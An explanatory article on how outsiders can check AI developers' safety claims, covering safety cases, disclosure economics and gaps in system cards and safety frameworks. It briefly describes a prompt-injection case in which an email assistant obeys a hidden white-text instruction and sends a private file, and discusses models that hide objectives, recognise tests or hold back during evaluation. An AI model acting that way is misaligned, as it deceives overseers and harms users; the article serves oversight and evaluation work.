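# Access to Information about AI Risks and the Checking of Developers' Claims

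## What is a verifiable claim about an AI system?

A verifiable claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement precise enough for evidence to show it false. For example, one compliant answer would refute the claim "This chatbot refuses all 500 requests on this list", whereas "This chatbot is safe" is too vague for any particular result to refute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) bases a programme for AI governance on verifiable claims. It proposes ten ways for people outside an AI company to check what the company says about its own systems. Its 59 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and the lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at the AI company OpenAI.

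Developers, the organisations that train AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, make most of the claims at issue. The most important claims concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers report their evaluations, and the risks they found, in a system card published with the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument,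 supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on these documents, but few of them can see the underlying training data, test logs and internal discussions, which the developer holds. The article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5 when it released the model in June 2026. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it. But developers also have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they compete on capability and speed while judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and that readers can rarely tell from public documents whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. It also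 warns that a careless developer can make the same safety claim as a careful one at lower cost, and that a buyer who cannot tell the two apart has no reason to pay for the care.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI systems differ in what would refute them, and it helps to sort them into four kinds.

Capability claims concern what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, opens by claiming that the model advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Anyone with access to this model and its rivals can test the claim by giving them the same tasks and comparing the results.

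Safeguard claims concern how well a developer's protections work. According to the same summary, Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. "Prevent" is a strong word because a single user who got a forbidden task done would refute the claim. But the sentence on its own doesn't specify which tasks it covers, so a critic could not yet tell whether a given success counted as a refutation.

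Process claims concern how a developer built and tested a model. For example, Anthropic's launch post *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that the company's automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5, similar to the level in an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Test records could show whether Anthropic ran the assessment and got that result, but they would not by themselves show whether the model behaves well in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, and that it is not sufficient to conclude "we tested it with the best available techniques".

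Commitments are claims about what a developer will do. The sample claims that Brundage and colleagues listed in 2020 include a promise to follow the data-usage protocols the developer has specified and a promise to act in line with society's interests. An outsider can compare the developer's later conduct with the written protocols, but no such text defines society's interests, so two honest people could disagree about whether the developer had kept that promise.

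Within the first two kinds, claims that something is present need very different evidence from claims that it is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour can establish that it has a capability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. This is a practical worry because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The argument shows that behavioural tests alone cannot prove absence, but they still rule out every model that hides its objective badly, so passing them should raise a reader's confidence somewhat.

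### Evidence, proof and trust

In a 2020 paper, Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This definition allows for partial confidence, since the evidence need only make a claim more or less likely. The paper distinguishes verifiable claims from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish with certainty that a program or chip has a stated property, given stated assumptions.

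A practical reason for the looser sense was that formal methods for machine-learning models were still at an early stage in 2020. Real models were too large for them, and researchers could not express most of the interesting properties mathematically. One property they could express was pointwise robustness, which means that a model withstands a defined class of disturbances at one given input. It does not cover other inputs. The conventional code around a model was easier to analyze. Researchers who ran a formal analysis tool on YOLO, a common machine-vision program, found memory leaks and possible divisions by zero. Such errors matter, but fixing them all would not show that a model will refuse, for example, to help someone commit a burglary.

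*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that developers should make verifiable claims because ethics principles were no longer enough to earn trust. More than 80 AI organisations had published such principles, but these were not binding and outsiders could not tell whether developers followed them, which contributed to accusations of "ethics washing". The paper compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions behind airline safety, far more than because of the manufacturer's publicity. On this view, principles still set the standard for judging a developer, but someone had to supply evidence of the developer's conduct.

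The paper's goal was calibrated trust, meaning confidence in proportion to the evidence. It warned that where nobody can check claims, people could swing between blind trust and blind rejection, and so use AI both too much and too little. It also argued that a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals take precautions has a reason to skip its own, and that claims rivals can check would weaken that reason.

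### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers had to connect broad assurances to checkable facts long before AI developers did. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes a notation that Adelard, a safety-engineering company, developed for this purpose. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence use it widely. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "unit testing is complete". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as a hardware reliability report, and an argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Broad claims are supported by narrower sub-claims, and the narrowest are supported directly by evidence.

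*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the notation to the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. It splits claims into parts (decomposition) and replaces claims about the world with claims about something similar that can be tested (substitution). Each step depends on an assumption, which the paper states as a side-claim so that critics can challenge it. The paper also lists defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might fail to support the claim.

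A clear structure does not guarantee a good argument. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 specifies what an assurance case (the general form of a safety case) must contain and how its parts connect, but it expressly sets no requirement on the quality of the contents. A neat diagram can rest on a poor test, although the notation shows the reader where to look for one.

Making a claim precise enough to check can also narrow it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through the statement "a person approves every external email", made by a fictional firm about an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. To make the statement checkable, the paper fixes four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The resulting claim covers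 only emails with attachments, sent in one month, under version 3 of one policy. A checker can then find it supported, contradicted, or undecidable because a record is missing. One unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. The statement "our agent is safe" cannot be checked in this way because it specifies none of the four things.

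### From "our model is safe" to a claim someone can refute

Suppose that a developer says "our model is safe". An invented example, which follows the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, shows what a checkable replacement for part of that statement might look like:

> With its safeguards switched off, Model M, version 2.1, does not make people without security training as good as cybersecurity apprentices at either finding or exploiting flaws in the control software of power and water utilities. The claim covers use through the developer's interface, with web search and code execution, until the developer changes the model. It counts as refuted if, on either of two sets of tasks fixed in advance, 50 novices using M solve on average at least as many tasks as 50 apprentices without it.

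The version matters because a result for 2.1 need not hold for 2.2. The harm has an attacker, a method and a target. The claim is purely about capability because the safeguards are switched off. If they were on, a good result might reflect the safeguards and would last only as long as they did. The conditions of use matter because a model that can run code may do more than one that can only write it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* recommends that developers state who will have access, which tools the system can use, what oversight applies and what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

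The argument first divides the claim into two sub-claims, that novices with M do not reach apprentice level at finding flaws and that they do not reach it at exploiting them. This division depends on the side-claim that finding and exploiting flaws are the steps that matter. Someone who thinks that novices mostly get stuck earlier, at working out what equipment a utility runs, would reject that side-claim. The argument then replaces each sub-claim about real utilities with a claim about a set of exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system. This substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real control software and that the novices had enough time and instruction to get the best out of M. The evidence consists of both groups' scores, the exercises themselves, expert judgements of their realism, and a record of the test conditions. Defeaters would include signs that M recognised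 the test and held back, or a later software tool that makes M much better at such work.

The template's choice of attackers is also open to doubt. Goemans and colleagues begin with the least sophisticated attacks, reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But an expert who knows what to ask may get useful help from a model that doesn't help a novice. The tests also miss entirely new types of attack, for which the template relies on monitoring after release.

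### Ten ways to support a claim

Exercises and scores are one source of evidence. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms that could supply more, grouped by whether they act on institutions, software or hardware. The group included incident sharing because it thought outsiders scrutinise claims better when the risks are common knowledge.

| Mechanism | What it lets an outsider check |
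|---|---|
| **Institutional** | |
| Third-party auditing | Whether a developer's claims agree with its private records and systems |
| Red team exercises (staged attacks on one's own system) | Whether the developer has searched for flaws as an attacker would |
| Bias and safety bounties (rewards for reported faults) | Whether people with no tie to the developer can find faults it missed |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Whether a claim takes account of failures that have already occurred |
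| **Software** | |
| Audit trails (logs of development and operation) | Which steps led to a design decision or an accident |
| Interpretability (study of a model's inner workings) | Whether a model reaches its outputs in the way the developer describes |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Whether personal data stayed protected during training and use |
| **Hardware** | |
| Secure hardware for machine learning | Whether data and models stayed inside a protected part of a chip |
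| High-precision compute measurement | Whether the computing power a project used matches what the developer reported |
| Computing power for academic researchers | Whether a developer's results hold up when scientists without a financial stake repeat them |

The entries contribute to verification in different ways. An audit trail provides evidence about one system, while computing power for academics helps produce evidence only once someone uses it. The authors expected that a combination would be needed and said they did not know which claims were most important to verify.

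They also acknowledged that verifiable claims would not ensure responsible development. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public cares about the general ones. The claim about Model M, for example, does not cover biological weapons, fraud or any target other than utilities. A developer could add a claim for each, but "our model is safe" would then depend on a further claim that the list of dangers is complete. Goemans and colleagues leave that claim out of their template and expect developers to rely on outside assessors for it.

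A claim that can be checked will not necessarily be checked. Consumers often choose a product for convenience even when it conflicts with their values, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that the burden of checking should not fall on them. Even proof that a claim is false may change nothing if the people harmed by a system lack the power to make its developer respond. The paper therefore calls for regulation that requires developers to provide evidence for their important claims and limits the use of AI where the means of ensuring responsible development are missing.

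## Why would knowing the risks make a claim easier to check?

Most of the ten mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 help outsiders gather evidence about one particular system. Incident sharing is less direct, because a report of one system's failure also helps people examining other systems. Brundage and colleagues wanted the risks to be common knowledge because an incident report alerts some readers to a risk they had not considered, and they can then ask developers better questions. The same reasoning applies to other information about how an AI system could cause harm, such as test results, threat descriptions and known weaknesses of safeguards.

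The paper also explains why such knowledge is scarce. A developer that publishes an incident bears the embarrassment alone, while everyone who reads the report can benefit. Developers therefore have an incentive to report mostly good news, which gives the public, regulators and users a skewed picture of the dangers. The paper argues that better-informed outsiders ask better questions but does not measure whether they do, and several steps in the argument could each be wrong independently.

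### From a known risk to a specific question

Suppose a developer claims that its email assistant, an AI agent that reads and answers a user's messages, "protects confidential mail". An outside tester who knows little about such assistants would probably pose as a dishonest user, ask for other people's messages and see whether the assistant refuses. Then someone publishes a case in which a similar assistant obeyed an instruction hidden in an incoming message and sent a private file to the stranger who had written the message.

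The tester can now ask the developer whether it tried hidden instructions, how many kinds it tried and what happened. She can run her own test by sending the assistant a message with an instruction in white text on a white background. She knows that a single confidential file sent to an address the user never approved would contradict the claim. She can also reread the developer's system card and notice that its pages on privacy cover only requests from users.

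Noticing that a test is missing is especially hard without risk information. A competent reader can judge a test from its description, but she needs some idea of which tests should be there to notice that one is absent.

The word "common" matters too. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The tester only needs to know about the risk herself, but what the developer discloses can depend on what it thinks its customers know. If it thinks they have never heard of hidden instructions, it can leave the subject out of its system card at little risk, but if it knows they have read about the problem, it has to expect them to notice the omission.

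### How much a passed test should reassure

The benefit of knowing the risks depends on how good a test that knowledge makes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 100 email assistants have the hidden-instruction flaw, and that no test fails an assistant without it. A generic safety test that catches 10% of the flawed assistants fails 2 and passes 98. Of those 98, 18 have the flaw, so an assistant that passes still has an 18% chance of being flawed. A targeted test, which tries many hidden instructions, catches 80% of the flawed assistants. It fails 16 and passes 84, of which 4 have the flaw, so the chance after a pass drops to about 5%.

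A developer that ran either test could truthfully say its assistant had passed a safety test. A reader who has never heard of hidden instructions would have no reason to ask which test it was, and would give the developer the same credit in both cases.

News of an incident may also lead readers to raise their estimate of how common the flaw is. The second row of this table shows the result if they double it.

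| Chance of the flaw before testing | After a pass on the generic test | After a pass on the targeted test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 5% |
| 40% | 38% | 12% |

Someone who starts at 40% and sees a pass on the targeted test ends up less worried than someone who starts at 20% and sees a pass on only the generic test. The news is worst for a developer that ran only the generic test, because its readers' estimates rise from 18% to 38%. That gives the developer a reason to run the targeted test, provided that its readers know the difference between the two.

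All this assumes that the targeted test keeps catching 80% of flawed assistants. Once a test is public, a developer can train its assistant on the test's instructions, and the assistant may then pass while still obeying differently worded ones. If the catch rate falls to 10%, the targeted test is no more informative than the generic one. For some risks, such as the hidden objectives that Seth and Sankarapu describe, nobody has a good test, so readers who know about the danger have a reason for doubt but hardly any way to resolve it. Passing a targeted test also gives no evidence about other flaws, and a public that has heard a great deal about one failure may ask about little else.

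### When silence counts as bad news

In the email example, the outsider investigates. Economists have asked when the informed party would volunteer the evidence instead. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. Economists call this unravelling.

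Suppose that each developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Each can publish proof of its score or stay silent, and none can fake a proof. Customers pay according to the safety they expect. If every developer stayed silent, customers would expect the average score, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those have published, customers expect only 0.25 from the ones still silent, so the developers between 0.25 and 0.5 publish as well. The expectation then falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

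Unravelling depends on developers being able to prove their scores. If they could only assert them, all of them would assert a 1 and customers would learn nothing. Economists call costless statements that nobody can check cheap talk. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) notes that senders in cheap-talk experiments typically reveal more of the truth than theory predicts for people who care only about their earnings, and that receivers trust them too much. "Our model is safe" is close to cheap talk, and a developer's failure to say it would tell a reader little, since any developer can say it. But if careful developers can make a precise claim and prove it, a rival's failure to do the same starts to look suspicious. Verifiable claims therefore let readers learn more from a developer's silence, as well as test its statements more easily.

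### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Full unravelling also requires customers to be sure that every developer has the evidence. Suppose that only half of the developers have tested their models, that customers cannot tell which half, and that a developer without results cannot prove that it has none. Silence could then come from a developer with a bad result or from one with no result. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the study of this problem to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye and a 1988 paper by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon.

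Let t be the score below which a developer with evidence prefers to stay silent. Half of all developers have no evidence, and their average safety is 1/2. A further share, t/2, have evidence and hide it, and their average safety is t/2. When customers meet silence, they therefore expect a safety of

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) ÷ (2 + 2t).

A developer whose score is exactly t does equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this expression must equal t. The condition simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every developer with evidence of a score below 0.41 stays silent. They make up only about 29% of the silent group, and outsiders can't tell them from the other 71%, which have no evidence to publish.

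As more developers test, it becomes harder for one with bad results to pass as one that hasn't tested. If 90% of them hold evidence, the same calculation puts the cut-off at about 0.24. Requiring every developer to run a certain test could therefore increase disclosure even if publication stayed voluntary. Wide knowledge of a risk may have a similar but milder effect, because it makes "we never looked" a less believable excuse.

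A developer can still keep that excuse true by not investigating. *Covert learning and disclosure* gives conditions under which a sender who privately decides what to investigate still reveals everything it finds. This result somewhat eases the concern about concealment, but it does not help with tests that nobody ran.

Disclosure can also harm the developer. A full account of a weakness may help attackers, give rivals a hint or invite a lawsuit. Suppose again that every developer has evidence, but that publishing it causes each of them a loss of 0.1 on the safety scale. A developer at the cut-off, with a score of t, gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible if and only if every sender does at least as well after the loss as it would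 if readers assumed the worst about it. A loss equal to a tenth of each developer's own score would meet that condition, and every developer would still publish.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Even where developers have the evidence and can easily publish it, the theory assumes that readers will be suspicious if they don't, and experiments have found fewer suspicious readers than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information, and the senders correctly expected this lack of scepticism.

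Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, built on that design and measured the gap. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. In theory, the first player reveals every number above 1, so the right guess after silence is 1. In the experiment, players revealed the number only 16.5% of the time when it was 1 or 2, compared with 57.2% across all numbers. Because the five numbers were equally likely, these rates imply that the number was 1 or 2 in nearly four out of five cases of silence. Yet guesses after silence were close to 3, the average of all five numbers, which would be a reasonable guess only if silence carried no information.

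In a second version, the sender had two secret numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. The share of 1s and 2s that senders revealed doubled to 33.4%. Senders expected receivers who saw one number and a blank to become suspicious of the blank, but the receivers' guesses hardly changed. If developers reason the same way, a standard list of risks with a space for each could lead them to disclose more bad news. But the effect would depend on developers overestimating how suspicious readers are of blanks, and they might learn that readers are less suspicious than they thought.

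Readers can also learn. Farina and Leccese report that in several earlier experiments the shortfall tended to disappear as players gained experience. Those players quickly found out what had been withheld, but a customer who reads a system card may wait months for an omitted flaw to appear, or may never connect the harm with the omission.

### Choosing which results to show

A developer can run many tests and publish only the flattering ones, which is easier than staying silent. The experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues studied this choice. Each sender had genuine but imperfect pieces of evidence and could show the receiver at most one or at most three, depending on the version of the game. Senders who could show everything they had often hid the bad evidence, while those with 10 or 50 pieces mostly picked the best. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of pieces grew, but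 still guessed too high. The paper concludes that selection misled receivers more than concealment did overall, mainly because it was much more common. A minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicts, declining to show misleadingly good evidence when they knew the truth was bad.

A reported pass is weaker evidence when the developer chose it from a larger pool of tests. Suppose a model fails nine out of ten tests of a certain kind, and the results are independent. It still has a 99.5% chance of passing at least one test out of 50. A single pass is therefore good evidence if the developer ran only one test, but almost worthless if the developer ran 50 and chose which to report. The receivers in the experiment at least knew how large the pool was, whereas readers of a system card usually have to guess.

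This makes requiring developers to publish results less effective. Farina and colleagues argue that requiring a certain number of results does little when the pool is large, because senders already show that many and will keep choosing the best. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden differences in quality affect markets for AI, raises the same worry about AI suppliers, which can advertise favourable benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and under-report safety risks. Information about risks allows a different remedy, in which an outsider names the test that matters and gets its result whatever it is, so the developer cannot choose which result to show.

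### Readers who do not know what is missing

An outsider has to know that a risk exists to name the test for it. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who knows that furnaces can leak carbon monoxide might ask why the chart leaves this out, but the chart would look complete to someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide.

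Game theorists call the second buyer's condition unawareness. An uncertain buyer wonders whether the furnace leaks, while an unaware buyer never thinks of the question and so cannot treat the seller's silence as a bad sign. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) find that the seller ends up disclosing everything when everyone is aware of every relevant feature, but may not when the buyer is unaware of one. In a related model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a firm knows whether an ingredient in its product is harmful, while some customers do not know that the ingredient exists. The firm can keep quiet, reveal only that the ingredient may carry a risk, or reveal how much of it the product contains. Some customers may remain unaware even if the firm reveals everything.

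These models support the 2020 thesis better than its own text does. When a risk becomes public knowledge, readers who were unaware of it become uncertain whether it applies, and only then can they treat a developer's silence about it as a warning.

The experimental support is weaker. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) ran a game in which a seller could disclose information about two features of a good. Some buyers knew from the start that both features existed, and others knew about only one. The results fitted the theory's prediction that sellers would disclose fully only when buyers knew about both features, but not for the reason the theory gives. When buyers knew about only one feature, sellers naively brought up the other, and buyers became confused. These buyers had to understand a new feature in the middle of a sale, with only the seller to explain it. Readers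 who had learned about a risk earlier, from someone with nothing to sell, might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition among interested parties reveals the truth. They found that a decision-maker who is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for one who is neither. Competition can help more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. AI companies have opposed interests when one company's model has a flaw that the others lack, and rivals might then tell customers what that company has left out. If all their models obey hidden instructions, however, none of the companies gains much by raising the subject.

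### Seeing is not understanding

The economic models treat disclosures as something readers can understand and use, but critics of transparency doubt this. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), list ten limits of the idea that looking inside an algorithmic system makes it accountable. People may see a system's parts without understanding how it behaves, and an organisation can bury important facts under a mass of unimportant ones. Disclosure may also change nothing if the people who read it have no power over the organisation. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people and machines rather than the machine alone.

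*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, makes a legal version of the objection. It argues that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The code may not show how the program will behave on real data, and a reader cannot tell from the code whether it produced a given decision. For example, an official who runs a lottery could publish a fair program, run it until a friend wins and announce only that result. The paper favors having systems produce proof that they followed an announced rule, which can be done without publishing the code.

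In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that public bodies had become more open without becoming more trusted. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and openness does not reliably prevent deception. People may become evasive when they know the public will read what they write, and large amounts of unsorted information can make it harder for readers to judge whom to believe. She argued that people need to be able to question and check what others tell them in order to place their trust well.

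These criticisms are strongest against a policy of publishing more of everything. Risk information can help with overload, because a reader who knows about hidden instructions can go straight to the relevant pages of a 200-page system card. But someone has to sort the information first, since an unranked list of 300 possible dangers would only add to the reading. The point about the lottery is also compatible with the thesis, as long as nobody mistakes knowledge of a risk for evidence about a particular system. An observer who knows that lotteries can be rerun has a reason to ask how many times the official ran this one. O'Neill's demand for information that people can check is close to Brundage and colleagues' case for verifiable claims.

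Policy writers have largely accepted that publication alone is not enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, sums up its approach as "trust but verify". It calls for developers to publish more about their systems, along with independent checks of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers.

A check can itself be uninformative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns reviews that outside evaluators carry out within an AI company, warns that telling the public only that a review took place could create "a false sense of security". Readers would not know what the evaluators found or whether the company fixed it, and might take the review itself as a sign that all was well.

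The objection about power remains, and risk information offers no answer to it.

### What the thesis needs

Information about a risk can create some of the conditions that make it useful for checking claims. It makes readers aware of the danger and, if it spreads widely enough, makes developers aware that their readers know. But someone still has to run a test that would probably have caught the flaw. Readers also need reason to believe that the developer has the result, because otherwise the developer can plausibly say it has no data. And someone other than the developer needs a say in which results are published.

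The experiments suggest that ordinary readers will not be suspicious enough on their own. Players who knew all the rules of a very simple game still treated silence as neutral, and a system card is much harder to read than a number from 1 to 5. The sophisticated decision-makers Milgrom and Roberts had in mind are more likely to be auditors, insurers or regulators, who read many of these documents and learn what they tend to omit. They can also penalise silence by withholding something the developer wants, such as a favourable opinion, an insurance policy or a licence.

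## What do developers publish about risk, and can outsiders check it?

Since 2025, several research groups have compared developers' safety documents and recorded what was missing. Most scored whether a document includes a given detail. A developer can fully document a bad test, so a high score does not mean the testing was good, but the gaps show what readers have to take on trust.

### Tests of biological and chemical risk

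Frontier developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how, in spring 2025, OpenAI reported such tests for o3, Anthropic for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

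The researchers compared the cards with STREAM, a reporting standard that they had helped to write and that came out after the cards. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions in a test, the exact version of the model and the scores of human experts. Some criteria are alternatives (one set for tests that people grade, another for tests that software grades), so at most 23 apply to any one report. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They invited each company to object before they finished.

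A report combining the best treatment of each criterion from the three cards would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria, partly meet another eight and miss seven. No company came close to that for any single test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, even counting partial credit, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer biology questions.

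Some of the missing details change what a score means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it scored higher but not whether its scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. One of these comparisons was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model.

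The format of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a version that asks for one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation that built the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is considerably harder. It later ran that version on o3 and on an older model, o1:

| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
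| Pick every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

Results on the easier version suggest that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor, but results on the harder one suggest that it was. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so there is no sign of concealment. But a reader of the system card could not have known that the easier version might no longer distinguish between good models.

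None of the three cards contained an example question from any of the tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, a reader cannot tell whether the questions test textbook facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier study. The cards also did not fully describe elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance. No company stated concretely which results would have led it to a different conclusion.

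### What result would have counted as unsafe?

Outsiders can't verify a safety conclusion if no test result could have overturned it. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that many conclusions in the companies' spring 2025 evaluation reports come close to this, because the companies published scores and verdicts but rarely explained how they got from the scores to the verdicts.

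OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly exhausted as a measure, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed its danger threshold, but did not explain why these scores fell short or what score would have crossed it. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published six multiple-choice results but did not say what scores would have changed its conclusion.

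Anthropic published thresholds for many tests, but according to Stein-Perlman, it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests were decisive. It repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4, which it released without its stronger safeguards, was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but that could be true even if both models were dangerous.

One reasonable defence of high thresholds is that making a weapon takes more than answering questions. One commenter on the essay argued that existing tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so a model could score very well and still be of little practical help. This may well be right, but it means that a high score cannot show that a model is unable to help make a weapon. Only a low score can support that claim, because a model that fails simple questions will probably fail at harder work. Once models score as well as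 experts, developers need other evidence to conclude that the models are safe. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model freely for dangerous abilities, but did not publish the results.

A model may score low only because the testers did not try hard enough. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On its only test of AI research skill, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 when it gave a model a single attempt, and about 0.72 when it later counted several attempts. Such a jump is not surprising, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these cases, because companies publish too little about elicitation for anyone to count how common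 the problem is. But poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker, which favours a developer that wants to conclude that the model is safe.

Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for a company to explain how it interprets its results and what would change its mind. Reed and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the science is young, that a company may have to weigh many kinds of evidence together, and that a fixed rule could be wrong. They still want companies to publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, which the companies could revise. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that departed from its list would have to explain why, and readers could judge the explanation.

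Google's response to criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro did not make its safety claims easier to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had promised to be publicly transparent about its safety evaluations, except where information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). In spring 2025 it released a preview of the model without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Critics called the card it later published "minimal" and complained that Google would not confirm whether government testers had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that a spokesperson answered in August that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This answer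 disclosed that the institute had taken part, but not what it had tested or found.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, although some evaluators and companies publish more elsewhere. They also cite analyses in which the quality of reporting has declined over time. Reed and colleagues, however, had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Both accounts could be true if they describe different companies.

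### Promises that cannot be broken

Besides system cards, which each describe one model, developers publish safety frameworks that state what they will do about risks from future models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

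Vague wording is much of the problem. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. A company that promises to consider a pause keeps its promise whether or not it pauses. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several also judged their risks relative to their competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards without any company breaking its framework.

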